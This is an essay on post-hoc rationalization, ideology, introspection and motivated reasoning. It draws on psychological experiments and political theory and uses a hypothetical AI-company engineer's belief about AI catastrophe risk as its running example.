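# Rationalization and Ideology as Causes of Belief, and How People Reason about AI Risk

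## What does it mean to say that a belief was rationalized or came from an ideology?

Rationalization, or post-hoc rationalization, means finding reasons for a belief or an act after something else has produced it. An ideology, in the sense most common in political science, is a connected set of general ideas and values from which a person's opinions on particular questions supposedly follow. Both are used to explain why somebody believes something, as alternatives to the explanation people usually give for their own beliefs, which is that they thought about the matter and found good reasons. Psychologists, political scientists and philosophers have argued about these explanations for more than a century. The argument now has a practical use in disputes about artificial intelligence, where people on every side explain their opponents' views by salary, temperament or politics.

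Suppose an engineer at an AI company thinks the risk of catastrophe is small. When a friend asks why, she says that developers release a version, watch it fail in minor ways and fix the faults before they build the next one, so a dangerous fault should show up while it is still small. This argument is her stated reason. A stated reason is the justification a person gives for a belief, to others or to themselves. Her argument could be sound, or it could fail, for instance if some faults stay hidden through several versions. But a charge of rationalization is about whether the argument has anything to do with why she believes the risk is small, not about whether it is sound.

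The catastrophe she has in mind is usually existential risk from AI, the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People in the field call their own estimate of this probability "P(doom)", and their estimates range from almost zero to near certainty. One camp thinks the probability is high on the present course and wants governments to slow or halt the most advanced work. Many who run the leading companies think the danger is real but that careful developers can manage it. Sceptics think the risk is tiny, or too speculative to plan for, and some of them complain that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already does. A small group, called successionists, think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Nobody can check any of these views against a record of past cases, which probably helps explain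 why the camps spend so much time on each other's motives.

### Three causal orders

The engineer's belief and her stated reason could relate to each other in at least three ways.

In the simplest case, the reason came before the belief. She came across the argument about gradual improvement, or worked it out from her experience of earlier versions, and it convinced her.

In another case, she starts with a prior commitment, which is any attachment she has before considering the evidence, such as an ideology, a group loyalty, a career or a published position. Suppose she has long thought that technology does best when governments leave it alone. She then remembers the faults that developers caught and scrutinizes any paper that reports a hidden one. Her argument still helped lead her to her belief, but it looks strong to her partly because of her prior commitment. When a commitment works by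 making her want a particular conclusion, psychologists call the process motivated reasoning, meaning that the desired conclusion affects how she searches for, judges or recalls evidence.

Alternatively, the belief may have come first. She settled into thinking the risk was small because her salary is good, her colleagues are relaxed about the risk, and believing otherwise would be unpleasant. She produced the argument later, when somebody asked. Only this case is rationalization in the strict sense. She isn't necessarily lying. If she sincerely but mistakenly names the argument as the source of her belief, she is confabulating.

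A salary can play a part in either of the last two cases. They differ in whether it biases her reading of the evidence or produces the belief without the evidence having any influence. An engineer who has seen many predicted disasters fail to happen may also start from a low probability and give little weight to a single alarming study. That starting probability is her prior belief, and it need not involve any wish. An observer can find this very hard to distinguish from motivated reasoning.

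To find out which order is the true one, it is better to consider what would change the belief than to ask her. Her answer would not settle the question, because people in confabulation experiments sincerely misreport the causes of their own choices.

| What came first | Someone refutes the argument | Her commitment changes, the evidence stays the same | Salary, colleagues and comfort go away |
|---|---|---|---|
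| The reason | Her confidence drops | Little happens | Little happens |
| A prior commitment | Her confidence drops if she accepts the refutation, but she resists accepting it | The same evidence looks different to her | Little happens, unless these were the commitment |
| The belief | She keeps the belief and finds another argument | Little happens | The belief weakens, though nobody has answered the argument |

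This test is harder to apply in practice. If the argument and the salary would each be enough to sustain the belief, removing either one changes nothing, and an observer who removes only one will wrongly conclude that it had no effect. An engineer who replaces a refuted argument with a new one may be rationalizing, or she may have had four good arguments from the start and mentioned only one. Real interventions also rarely change one thing at a time. If she resigns and then grows worried, she has lost her salary, but also her old colleagues and her access to the company's internal results, and she may well have resigned because she was already starting to worry.

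The orders can also mix and change over time. Suppose she first used the argument to end an awkward conversation at dinner, then spent two years on a team that catalogues faults across versions, and the records supported the argument. By now she could leave the company and still think the risk small, but one serious fault that had gone unnoticed through five versions would make her doubt it. The argument began as a rationalization, but now it really does support her belief. So the origin of a belief can differ from what sustains it today, and the test by intervention mostly shows what sustains it today.

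All of this, including the table, also applies to people who think the risk is large. A campaigner who says the risk is large because nobody can verify what a trained system will aim at has a stated reason, but she also has an employer, friends and a published position.

### From Jones to Davidson

The psychological use of "rationalization" goes back to Ernest Jones, a British physician and follower of Freud, who read a paper on it at the first psychoanalytic congress in Salzburg in 1908. Freud, in *To Ernest Jones on the occasion of his fiftieth birthday* (1929), credited the paper with giving psychoanalysis an indispensable term. Jones reprinted it in *Papers on Psycho-Analysis* (1913), where he argued that people rationalize because everyone feels a need to give a connected and logical account of their own conduct and opinions. He first proposed "evasion" for explanations that people form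 mainly for themselves and "rationalisation" for those they form mainly for the people around them, but he could find no sharp line between the two and suggested using "rationalisation" for both.

Jones's two main examples have different causal orders. In the first, a man from a close Baptist family decides that he should not hold a belief merely because his friends do. He examines the evidence, finds it overwhelmingly on the Baptist side, and takes offence when somebody says he believes it because his father did. The same arguments seem obviously fallacious to a man from a Catholic home. According to Jones, upbringing makes certain arguments look more reasonable, so the commitment comes first. In the second example, a medical practice came before the reason later given for it. For centuries, doctors had given valerian, a foul-smelling drug, to patients with hysteria, on the theory that the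 womb was wandering about the body and that a bad smell would drive it back. Doctors kept prescribing valerian after the theory was abandoned, and teachers of neurology, who needed a reason to give their students, now said that it was an "antispasmodic".

The Baptist case has some force because it considers whether the same arguments would lead to a different conclusion after a different upbringing, though Jones only imagined this comparison. His more general rule is much weaker. He held that when a person finds a belief too obvious to need any inquiry into its origin, and resists such an inquiry, others are right to suspect a hidden origin. In the preface to the same book, he treated Freud's critics in much the same way, describing their objections as an understandable reaction to unwelcome findings. Under this rule, any objection to the diagnosis counts as confirming it, so a critic with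 a good objection has no way to show that it is good.

Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist and sociologist, built a theory of society on a similar split. In *The Mind and Society*, the English translation of his treatise, Pareto (1935) called the constant element in conduct that does not come from logic "residues", and the changeable reasoning people give for it "derivations". One of his examples is weather-magic, in which the impulse to control storms by ritual persists while the explanations of the ritual vary. Pareto also distinguished sharply between the truth of a doctrine and its usefulness to a society.

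Popular summaries such as the P2P Foundation's *Vilfredo Pareto's Residues vs Derivations* treat derivations as masks for instinct. Bouvier (2020), in *Pareto's Theory of Collective Beliefs*, objects that most interpreters overemphasize emotion in the theory and miss its cognitive side. If he is right, Pareto is a poor authority for the view that reasoning merely disguises feeling. The French sociologist Raymond Aron, in *Residues*, also reads Pareto as separating conduct that residues determine from conduct that knowingly pursues an interest, such as a man's attempt to seize power. By that distinction, if the engineer privately thinks the risk is large but calls it small to keep her job, she is pursuing an interest and deceiving her friend, not rationalizing.

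Jones and Pareto both assumed that a person can have a reason that has no effect. In a 1963 passage quoted in the lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, the philosopher Donald Davidson observed that a person can have a reason for an act and perform the act, but not for that reason. He argued that a reason explains an act only if it caused the act. Many philosophers at the time disagreed. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they denied that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" cited a cause of the kneeling. The same chapter credits Davidson with overturning that consensus and describes the causal view as now dominant.

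The causal view is dominant, but it has opponents. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* replies that Davidson's case depends on people who act on one reason rather than another, and that to explain such cases he needs the further idea that some reasons move a person more strongly than others. Opponents of the causal view can use that idea too. This objection is about what "because" means. It doesn't dispute Davidson's starting observation that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. A charge of rationalization needs little more than that observation. Davidson was writing about actions, but the same point applies to beliefs. The engineer may have the argument about gradual improvement and believe the risk is small, but not because of that argument.

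### Two meanings of ideology

Eagleton (1994) recounts in *Ideology* that the French aristocrat Destutt de Tracy coined the word in a prison cell during the Reign of Terror, as the name for a science of ideas and how people come by them. Napoleon turned it into an insult, calling Tracy's circle dreamers and windbags and blaming them for his defeat in Russia. The word has had both a neutral and a hostile use ever since.

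In its neutral sense, "ideology" refers to beliefs that tend to go together. The American political scientist Philip Converse found the term so muddled that he mostly wrote "belief system" instead. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) defines a belief system as a configuration of ideas and attitudes tied together by some form of constraint. Static constraint lets an observer predict one belief from another. For example, an observer who knows that someone opposes expanding Social Security can guess that he also opposes a sharply progressive income tax. Dynamic constraint means that a change in one element forces a change in another. Converse gives the example of a voter who likes a party and favours a policy that the party supports. If the party reverses its position and the voter gives up the policy but still likes the party, the party was more central to his belief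 system. This example applies the same test by intervention to two beliefs held by one person.

Logic does some of the tying. Converse reports an experiment by a researcher named McGuire, who scattered the propositions of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students and never pointed out the connections. When the students answered again a week later, their answers were more consistent. So reasons can have some pull even when nobody is pushing. But Converse thought the sources of constraint more psychological than logical, and more social than psychological. A few people assemble the packages, and others take them over as natural wholes, often knowing that two ideas go together without knowing why. He noted that the American temperance movement, which by his day seemed a logical ally of the small-town Republican right, had had important allies on the urban left some eighty years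 earlier, on grounds that its supporters argued equally well. Even in the neutral sense, then, "her opinion follows from her ideology" can mean that she derived it, or only that it came in the same parcel. (His survey evidence on how many voters have such a system at all is another matter.)

The hostile use of "ideology" concerns whose interests the ideas serve. It comes chiefly from Marx and Engels, who traced political, legal and religious ideas back to economic conditions and the position of classes. In *Engels to Franz Mehring*, a letter of July 1893, Engels described ideology as a process that a thinker carries out consciously but "with a false consciousness". By his definition, the thinker does not know his real motives and so imagines false ones. Jones described nearly the same process fifteen years later as rationalization, but with buried feeling as the motive instead of class interest.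 Engels also thought that ideas have effects of their own. In the same letter he insisted that something produced by economic facts can act back on its causes, much as the engineer's dinner-table argument later came to support her belief.

The sociologist Karl Mannheim divided the hostile use of "ideology" in two. The particular conception, in a passage quoted on the page *Karl Mannheim*, treats an opponent's claims as more or less conscious disguises of a situation that it would not suit him to see clearly. The total conception, as *Précis of Mannheim's Ideology and Utopia* explains, covers a group's entire worldview. In his critique *a new concept of ideology* (1930), the philosopher Max Horkheimer pointed out that, on the total conception, historical and social conditions determine even a person's categories and forms of perception, and examining individual interests no longer explains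 what the person believes. This seems closer to a prior commitment than to a reason made up afterwards, and the commitment is so deep that nobody could set it aside to run the test. The total conception also applies to whoever uses it. Eagleton raises a similar difficulty for Tracy's circle, who thought that circumstances shape everyone's ideas but exempted their own idea of reason.

Marx may not have meant that a belief is defective when he called it ideological. *The Real World of Ideology* (McCarney, 1980) argues that for Marx, a belief is ideological because of its role in the struggle between classes, whether or not anything is wrong with it as knowledge. McCarney admits that this reading goes against an established tradition. If he is right, calling the engineer's view ideological means that it helps one side in that struggle, and her reasons for it may be as good as anyone's.

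In Engels's sense of the word, which is the more usual one, an ideology is already a rationalization, shared by a whole class or profession. Asking whether the engineer's belief came from an ideology or was rationalized then makes no sense, because both answers mean the same thing. The answers differ only if ideology means what Converse meant, a set of ideas that generates opinions. Even then, the two can be hard to tell apart in a particular case. Converse remarked that some ideas go together because they suit people in a certain position, who then develop arguments that the ideas belong together on principle. The engineer's conviction that technology does best when governments leave it alone could be a premise she reasons from, or something people in her line of work have found convenient to believe.

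## Do people know why they believe what they believe?

If a friend asks the engineer why she thinks the risk is small, she will probably answer sincerely and without hesitation. Whether her answer is correct depends on how well people can observe the causes of their own opinions. Psychologists have mostly tested this by controlling one cause of a choice, so that they know what influenced it, and then asking people why they made that choice.

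### When people name the wrong cause

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known test. Under the guise of a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but choices rose from left to right, and people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly whether it could have mattered, virtually everybody denied it. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, having set out to manipulate the smell of the garments.

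They also review an older experiment by a psychologist named Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion, and the person typically started on this solution within 45 seconds. Many then said that the idea had just come to them, and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord, and even these reports may have been guesses. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them said that this hint had helped and denied that the moving cord had.

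People also credit causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown, and cut a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies. The cut made no detectable difference to how moved the students said they were. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it increased the passage's impact. Students who saw the description only afterwards predicted almost exactly the same influence. Since both groups gave the same answer, those who had read the description were probably not observing anything in their own minds. On Nisbett and Wilson's theory, a person explains her own choice much as a stranger would, by picking a plausible cause, and she is right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

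These experiments are a poor guide to how often people are wrong about what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson said they had looked for situations in which people would misjudge the causes, though they added that they had been bad at predicting which influences would have an effect. Critics who reanalysed a related experiment by Nisbett and Bellows found clear evidence that the participants did have access to their mental processes.

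A factor can also influence a group's answers without making every member's explanation false. In another of the experiments, students who had memorized the word pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Cues like this raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%, but students explained their answers by saying, for example, that their mothers used Tide. About half of the students who gave an expected answer would have given it without the cue, so their explanations may well have been right.

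In split-brain patients, investigators could be more certain that the explanation was false, because the part of the brain that speaks had no access to the cause. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of these patients' brains to control epilepsy. In a trial from the 1970s, the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleague Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw only to a patient's left hemisphere, which handled speech, and a snowy scene only to his right. The patient then picked out related pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He stated this as fact. Very few people have had this operation, though, and the trial can't show how often people with intact brains are equally unaware of the causes of their choices.

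### Defending answers they never gave

Petter Johansson and colleagues found a way to get similar explanations from healthy people. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes their 2005 experiment, in which people looked at pairs of female faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenters then showed them the chosen face again and asked for their reasons, but on some trials they secretly showed the other face instead. People missed most of the swaps and explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Johansson's group called this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness". They also found few differences between the explanations of swapped choices and those of genuine ones, which might mean that people make up both kinds on the spot. It might also mean only that people talk about faces in the same way whether they are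 remembering a reason or inventing one.

Lars Hall and colleagues extended the method to moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). People rated how much they agreed with moral statements on a trick form, which let the researchers replace two statements with their opposites while leaving the ratings in place. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of the view they had just expressed.

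Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tried something similar during a close Swedish election. They altered people's answers on issues that divided the left and right coalitions to fit the opposite camp. Participants detected no more than 22% of the alterations, and some became willing to change their vote. The effect on voting may not be general. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, used the method in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Their participants were also less confident about the altered answers, even when they had not noticed the alteration, so they had apparently retained some trace of their original opinion.

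How long such changes last matters more for beliefs than whether they occur. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made Democrats and Republicans see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least momentarily. In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers on political issues, then measured the same attitudes later in the session and again after a week. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations, and a week later their attitudes still leaned towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who had argued for the false answers than among those who had only confirmed them. The arguments came after the false record and seem to have helped the new opinion last. However, a week is a short time, and the participants had no career or group of friends that depended on either view.

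People may not notice that they have changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions, with little outside pressure to do so. The writers' opinions moved towards the views they had argued for. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, the writers reported their new opinions.

It is reasonable to trust a form you have just filled in, so some people in the altered surveys may have been explaining what looked like reliable evidence of their own views. People can also invent reasons for answers they never gave, but this does not show that they invented the reasons for their actual answers.

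### Moral judgements that outlast their reasons

Around 2000, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues looked for moral judgements that people hold but cannot defend. They told students about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most students said this was wrong. When they brought up birth defects or emotional harm, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled out both. Many ran out of reasons but kept the judgement anyway, sometimes admitting they could not explain it. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, and took it as evidence that intuition usually produces moral judgements and that reasoning comes afterwards.

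In 2015, Edward Royzman and colleagues argued that the students did have reasons, which the interviewers had ruled out. A person can be told that Julie and Mark came to no harm and not believe it. When Royzman's group asked participants what they believed, many doubted that such an encounter would stay harmless, and others thought that incest is wrong whatever its consequences. Hardly anybody accepted the whole story, held no principle against the act and still condemned it. This weakens the evidence that the students' belief came before their reasons, because the interviewers had mostly stipulated those reasons away without refuting them.

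A better test is to change the fact that a stated reason depends on. The psychologists Dahl and Waltzer describe such a test in a commentary on *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020). Dahl's group asked teenagers and adults whether someone may save five people by pushing another man to his death. In the first study 81% said that it would be wrong, and nearly half of these explained that the victim had nothing to do with the situation. In the second study the victim had tried to kill the five, and only 27% objected. The judgement changed with the fact that people had cited, as it should if their reason was a real one. (A would-be murderer is also easier to dislike, so the change may not be entirely due to the reason they gave.)

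### The case for introspection

How well people report a cause depends partly on when and how they are asked. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who studied problem solving, argued around 1980 that people can validly report the thoughts they are attending to if they speak while they work or very soon afterwards. But to answer a question such as "why did you choose that?", a person has to report a cause, which may never have been among her thoughts. If it wasn't, she can only infer it. In most of the experiments above, researchers asked questions of this kind.

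Ben Newell and David Shanks were similarly strict in their 2014 critique of research on unconscious influences. They held that a test of awareness should come promptly and ask about whatever actually drove the decision. The stockings study arguably fails the second requirement. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested that shoppers may hold off on the garments they see early in favour of those they see later. If so, position mattered only by making the last pair seem better, and a shopper who said that the last pair seemed better was correctly reporting the final step in the decision. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that sceptical readings of the study are wrong about what introspection should be able to report.

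This objection applies better to the shoppers than to the engineer. She can be right that she finds the argument about gradual improvement strong, and still not know that she finds it strong because her colleagues are relaxed. A prior commitment would work this way, by making an argument seem strong to her without her knowing why.

More direct evidence for introspection comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Each participant made 100 choices between two hypothetical homes, or between two real films, that differed on nine attributes, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the standard model of such choices, a person multiplies a home's score on each attribute by the weight she gives that attribute, adds up the results and picks the home with the higher total. Someone who keeps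 choosing the larger home despite its worse kitchen must be giving size more weight than kitchen quality. The researchers estimated each person's weights from her choices and compared them with the weights she said she had used. Because earlier studies had wrongly assumed that everyone follows the standard model, the researchers also checked whether people had used any of three shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute, and found that only 40% of participants followed the standard model.

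| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and revealed weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who were right about all three shortcuts (chance: 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 would mean no relation, so people knew their weights well but were less accurate about their shortcuts. Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the homes, and the senior faculty among them predicted 0.32.

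If Nisbett and Wilson were right that people explain themselves as strangers would, a stranger with the same information should explain a person's choices about as well as that person does. Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurate guesses about how much weight the person gave each feature. For homes, the choosers' own reports explained twice as much of the variation in these weights as the observers' guesses did, and for films, five times as much. The researchers think it unlikely that the choosers relied on private theories about themselves, such as "I would hate a small home", instead of direct access to their thinking, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser demographically.

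The set-up made introspection easier, because the attributes were in a labelled table and the researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it harder to notice influences nobody has spelled out, and that in social matters they may prefer not to know or admit their biases. Individual accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others. The engineer's confidence that she understands her own mind is therefore weak evidence that she does.

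### Why people might believe reasons they invented

Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, argues that people come to believe the reasons they make up because doing so is useful. Much behaviour comes from instincts, habits and social norms rather than from weighing beliefs and desires. But evolution, experience and culture have shaped these influences, so the behaviour tends to suit the world. A person who works out which beliefs would have made her action sensible can therefore pick up true beliefs that she never had. Cushman calls the result a useful fiction, because the belief is often true even though it did not cause the act.

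Suppose a woman recoils from a snake by instinct, without knowing that many snakes are venomous. She could explain this by supposing that snakes bite or, just as well, that they shoot crossbows. Cushman proposes that people choose between such explanations roughly as Bayes' rule would require:

P(belief | act) ∝ P(act | belief) × P(belief)

The left side is the probability of the belief given the act, and ∝ means "is proportional to". On the right, the first term is the probability that somebody with that belief would act this way, and the second is the probability of the belief before taking the act into account. Either belief would make a person recoil, so the first term is about the same for both. The second term is much lower for the crossbow belief because animals can't use crossbows, so she concludes that snakes bite. She can then use this belief in new situations, for instance to warn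 her children, which she could not do with the instinct alone.

The laboratory evidence for this theory is thin. In one experiment Cushman cites, researchers tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. People came to like the supposed choice more, but by less than a tenth of a point on a six-point scale. Cushman concedes that the standard methods usually produce small effects. He replies that the researchers had assigned the choice at random, so people could learn almost nothing from it, whereas a traveller with a real but unexplained preference for Greece might learn something by explaining it. The reply is fair, but it leaves the useful kind of rationalization largely untested.

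The philosophers Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel object that the kind of rationalization Cushman describes is not typical. In their example, a cashier accidentally gives Dana 20 dollars in change instead of one. She notices, tells herself that a man who can't count shouldn't sell newspapers and that he sold her a damp one last week, and keeps the money. If she had seen a stranger do the same, she would have thought it plainly wrong. Dana came up with her reasons before she kept the money, and they allowed her to keep it. Self-interest distorted her search for reasons, though she never mentions it. Ellis and Schwitzgebel also argue that such reasoning spoils discussion, because if somebody refutes one of Dana's reasons she will find another, and nobody gets to examine the real basis of her view.

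Cushman accepted that self-serving rationalization exists and distinguished it from the kind that improves reasoning, but he left open whether the same mechanism produces both. The two seem to differ in what they explain. An engineer who has debugged systems for ten years may feel uneasy about a new one and only later explain why. Her reasons are, strictly speaking, rationalizations, but the unease may reflect real faults that she has learned to recognize. If her salary made her feel calm, her reasons for being calm would contain no information about the system's faults.

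### From quick choices to considered beliefs

Most of these experiments concern quick choices or single survey answers, so they show that a sincere reason can be false, but not that sincere reasons usually are. People may know why they hold a considered belief about AI better or worse than they know why they made a quick choice. The engineer may remember the evening she first read the argument about gradual improvement, and what she had thought that morning. But many small influences could also have acted on her over the years, with nothing to identify them, and her memory of her earlier opinion may have drifted towards her present one, as it did for Bem and McConnell's essay writers.

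Nisbett and Wilson's theory suggests that people will readily cite arguments as causes of their beliefs, even arguments that had little effect, because arguments are easy to notice and are respectable reasons to believe something. The influence of other people is easier to miss. Nisbett and Wilson cite experiments in which Latané and Darley found that people were less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses were present. Latané and Darley asked participants in every way they could think of whether the other people had influenced them, and the participants persistently said no. Responding to an emergency is very different from forming an opinion about AI, but if people also fail to notice social influence on their opinions, surveys that ask them why they reject AI risk will overstate the role of arguments and understate that of friends and colleagues.

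Confessions of bias need the same caution. Suppose the engineer resigns, comes to think the risk is large, and says her salary had blinded her. The idea that pay shapes an employee's opinions is familiar, so it would occur to her whether or not it was true in her case, much as the messy crib occurred to Updike's readers. The same applies to a campaigner who leaves her organization and says she had believed in the danger only because her friends did.

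## Does wanting a conclusion change how people judge evidence?

Suppose the engineer's company publishes a safety test in which its newest system does well. She finds the result reassuring, while a campaigner who reads the same report thinks it proves very little. Each could accuse the other of judging the test by whether it suits them. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people rate welcome evidence above unwelcome evidence. They have had much more trouble showing that wanting a conclusion causes the difference, because someone who expected a different result or trusted the company less could give the same ratings without preferring either conclusion.

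### How a wish could affect a conclusion

The psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the standard theory of motivated reasoning in 1990. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) explains that she distinguished accuracy goals from directional goals. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. The same person can have both. An engineer, for example, may badly want to know whether a system is safe and also badly want it to be safe. Researchers usually speak of motivated reasoning only when the directional goal is stronger.

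On Kunda's theory, a directional goal affects the steps by which people reach a belief, though it doesn't let them believe whatever they like. It first affects what the engineer remembers and chooses to read. When she judges what she has read, it can change how hard she thinks, so that she accepts a favourable study quickly but searches an unfavourable one for flaws. It can also change her standards. She might compare her own company's test with other companies' tests, but a critic's test with an ideal one.

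Kunda thought that people want to see themselves as objective, so they hold a desired conclusion only if they can find a respectable justification for it. On this view, the engineer needs a case that she could put to an impartial listener, and she has to give the conclusion up if she can't find one.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. On average, people remember information that agrees with their views slightly better, but the effect varies a great deal between studies. The effect on what people choose to read is larger. In a 2009 meta-analysis by William Hart and colleagues, the odds of choosing material that agreed with one's views were nearly twice the odds of choosing material that didn't. But a person may read an opponent's article to rebut it, so reading both sides doesn't prove that she is impartial. Hutmacher's group therefore think the clearest test is how people judge evidence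 already in front of them, which is what most experiments have measured.

Evidence also limits how far people can believe what they want. A man who believes he is a gifted runner will have trouble keeping that belief after he loses his first race badly, and some research suggests that people give up a preferred view once the evidence against it becomes overwhelming. Wishes can influence beliefs most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it is for forecasts of an AI catastrophe.

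### Why a brain would allow it

Kunda's theory leaves open why a brain that needs true beliefs would let wishes interfere with them. The blogger Scott Alexander suggests an answer in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning means repeating what turned out better than expected and avoiding what turned out worse. It works well for actions, because somebody mauled on a trip to lion country should become less inclined to go back. But it would be disastrous for eyesight, because seeing a lion is unpleasant, and a visual system that learned from reward would learn not to see lions. Alexander infers that reward trains the parts of the brain that choose actions but mostly doesn't train perception.

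Some actions are ways of finding something out, such as turning your head when you notice a yellowish blob in the corner of your eye. Opening your accounts when you suspect you are behind on your taxes is another, and people often put it off because the thought of checking is unpleasant. Thinking about a political question involves many small acts of this sort, such as picking a source, deciding how long to attend to it, or looking for an excuse. If people learn to repeat the acts that feel good and avoid those that feel bad, they could drift towards a comfortable conclusion without deciding to believe it.

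Alexander calls parts of this speculative. Seth Herd, who studied the brain basis of cognitive biases before he turned to AI safety, gives a similar account in the essay *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*. He argues that the brain combines the reward it expects from being right with the reward it expects from an answer that the person or her friends would like. He thinks people turn away from an unpleasant line of thought before they have consciously faced it, which would explain why motivated reasoning feels like ordinary reasoning. The engineer could not use this account to work out which conclusion her own wishes favor, because, as Herd points out, someone can also enjoy being the farsighted person who is willing to consider doom.

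### What the experiments found

Erica Dawson and colleagues tested for uneven scrutiny in 2002 with a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. People see one side of each of four cards and decide which to turn over to test a rule. Suppose the rule is that people with a certain emotional trait die young. A card for someone who lived long is worth turning over, because if that person has the trait, the rule is false. In a meta-analysis of 228 experiments with the puzzle, only about a quarter of people chose the equivalent card.

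Dawson's group gave some participants a reason to want the rule to be false, for instance by leading them to think that they had the trait themselves. According to Herd's essay, participants who disliked the rule chose correctly roughly 50% of the time, compared with about 15% for the others. A rule that expressed an unflattering stereotype of the participant's own group had a similar effect. Wanting the rule to be false made people reason better in this experiment, because they hoped to find a counterexample and so looked for one. Careful criticism of an unwelcome study can therefore be entirely correct, and the bias lies in failing to criticize welcome studies as carefully.

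In experiments published in 2006, the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge asked students to judge arguments on political questions such as gun control, and told them to be objective and set their feelings aside. They timed the students, then had them write down all their thoughts. According to Herd's summary, the students with the strongest views and the most knowledge spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. They had six or more thoughts against such an argument, and on average only about half a thought in its favour. The less committed students were more balanced, though they too mostly attacked arguments they disagreed with and supported those they agreed with.

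In 2019 Peter Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments on partisan bias, with more than 18,000 participants. Each experiment compared how people judged information that suited their politics with how they judged otherwise similar information that didn't. The average correlation between information suiting people's politics and their judging it favourably was 0.245, with little difference between liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). This is a moderate correlation by the standards of psychology. Herd translates it into roughly the difference between rating a study 3.5 and 4 on a seven-point scale.

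The similarity between liberals and conservatives depends partly on which topics researchers choose. Washburn and Skitka (2018), in *Science Denial Across the Political Divide*, point out that conservatives can look more hostile to science than liberals because researchers often ask about climate change. They expected more denial among liberals on subjects that conflict with liberal values, such as the safety of genetically modified food. Ditto's averages are therefore weak evidence about a new topic such as AI, where one side might have much more to lose from a given finding.

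### The rise and fall of motivated numeracy

In a study first circulated in 2013, Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues reported that skilled reasoners were more biased than less skilled ones. The researchers gave about 1,100 Americans a table of results from an imaginary trial of a skin cream.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

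The rash improved in 75% of the people who used the cream and in 84% of those who didn't, so the cream apparently did harm. At a glance it seems to work, because the largest number in the table, 223, is the number of people who used the cream and improved. Most participants drew the wrong conclusion, and those with better numerical skills were more often right.

Kahan's group gave other participants the same numbers, but described them as counts of cities where crime had gone down or up, with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In some versions the correct answer was that the ban had reduced crime, and in others that it had increased crime. Liberals and conservatives did better when the correct answer suited their side, and the gap between them was widest among the most numerate. The researchers called this motivated numeracy. They proposed that numerate people accept the obvious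 reading of the table if they like it, and do the division if they don't.

This finding became famous, partly because it suggested that education might make political disagreement worse, but it has not held up well. In 2021, Emil Persson and colleagues ran a preregistered replication, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. They did not find that numerate people were more biased. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro and colleagues found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample drawn to represent the American population.

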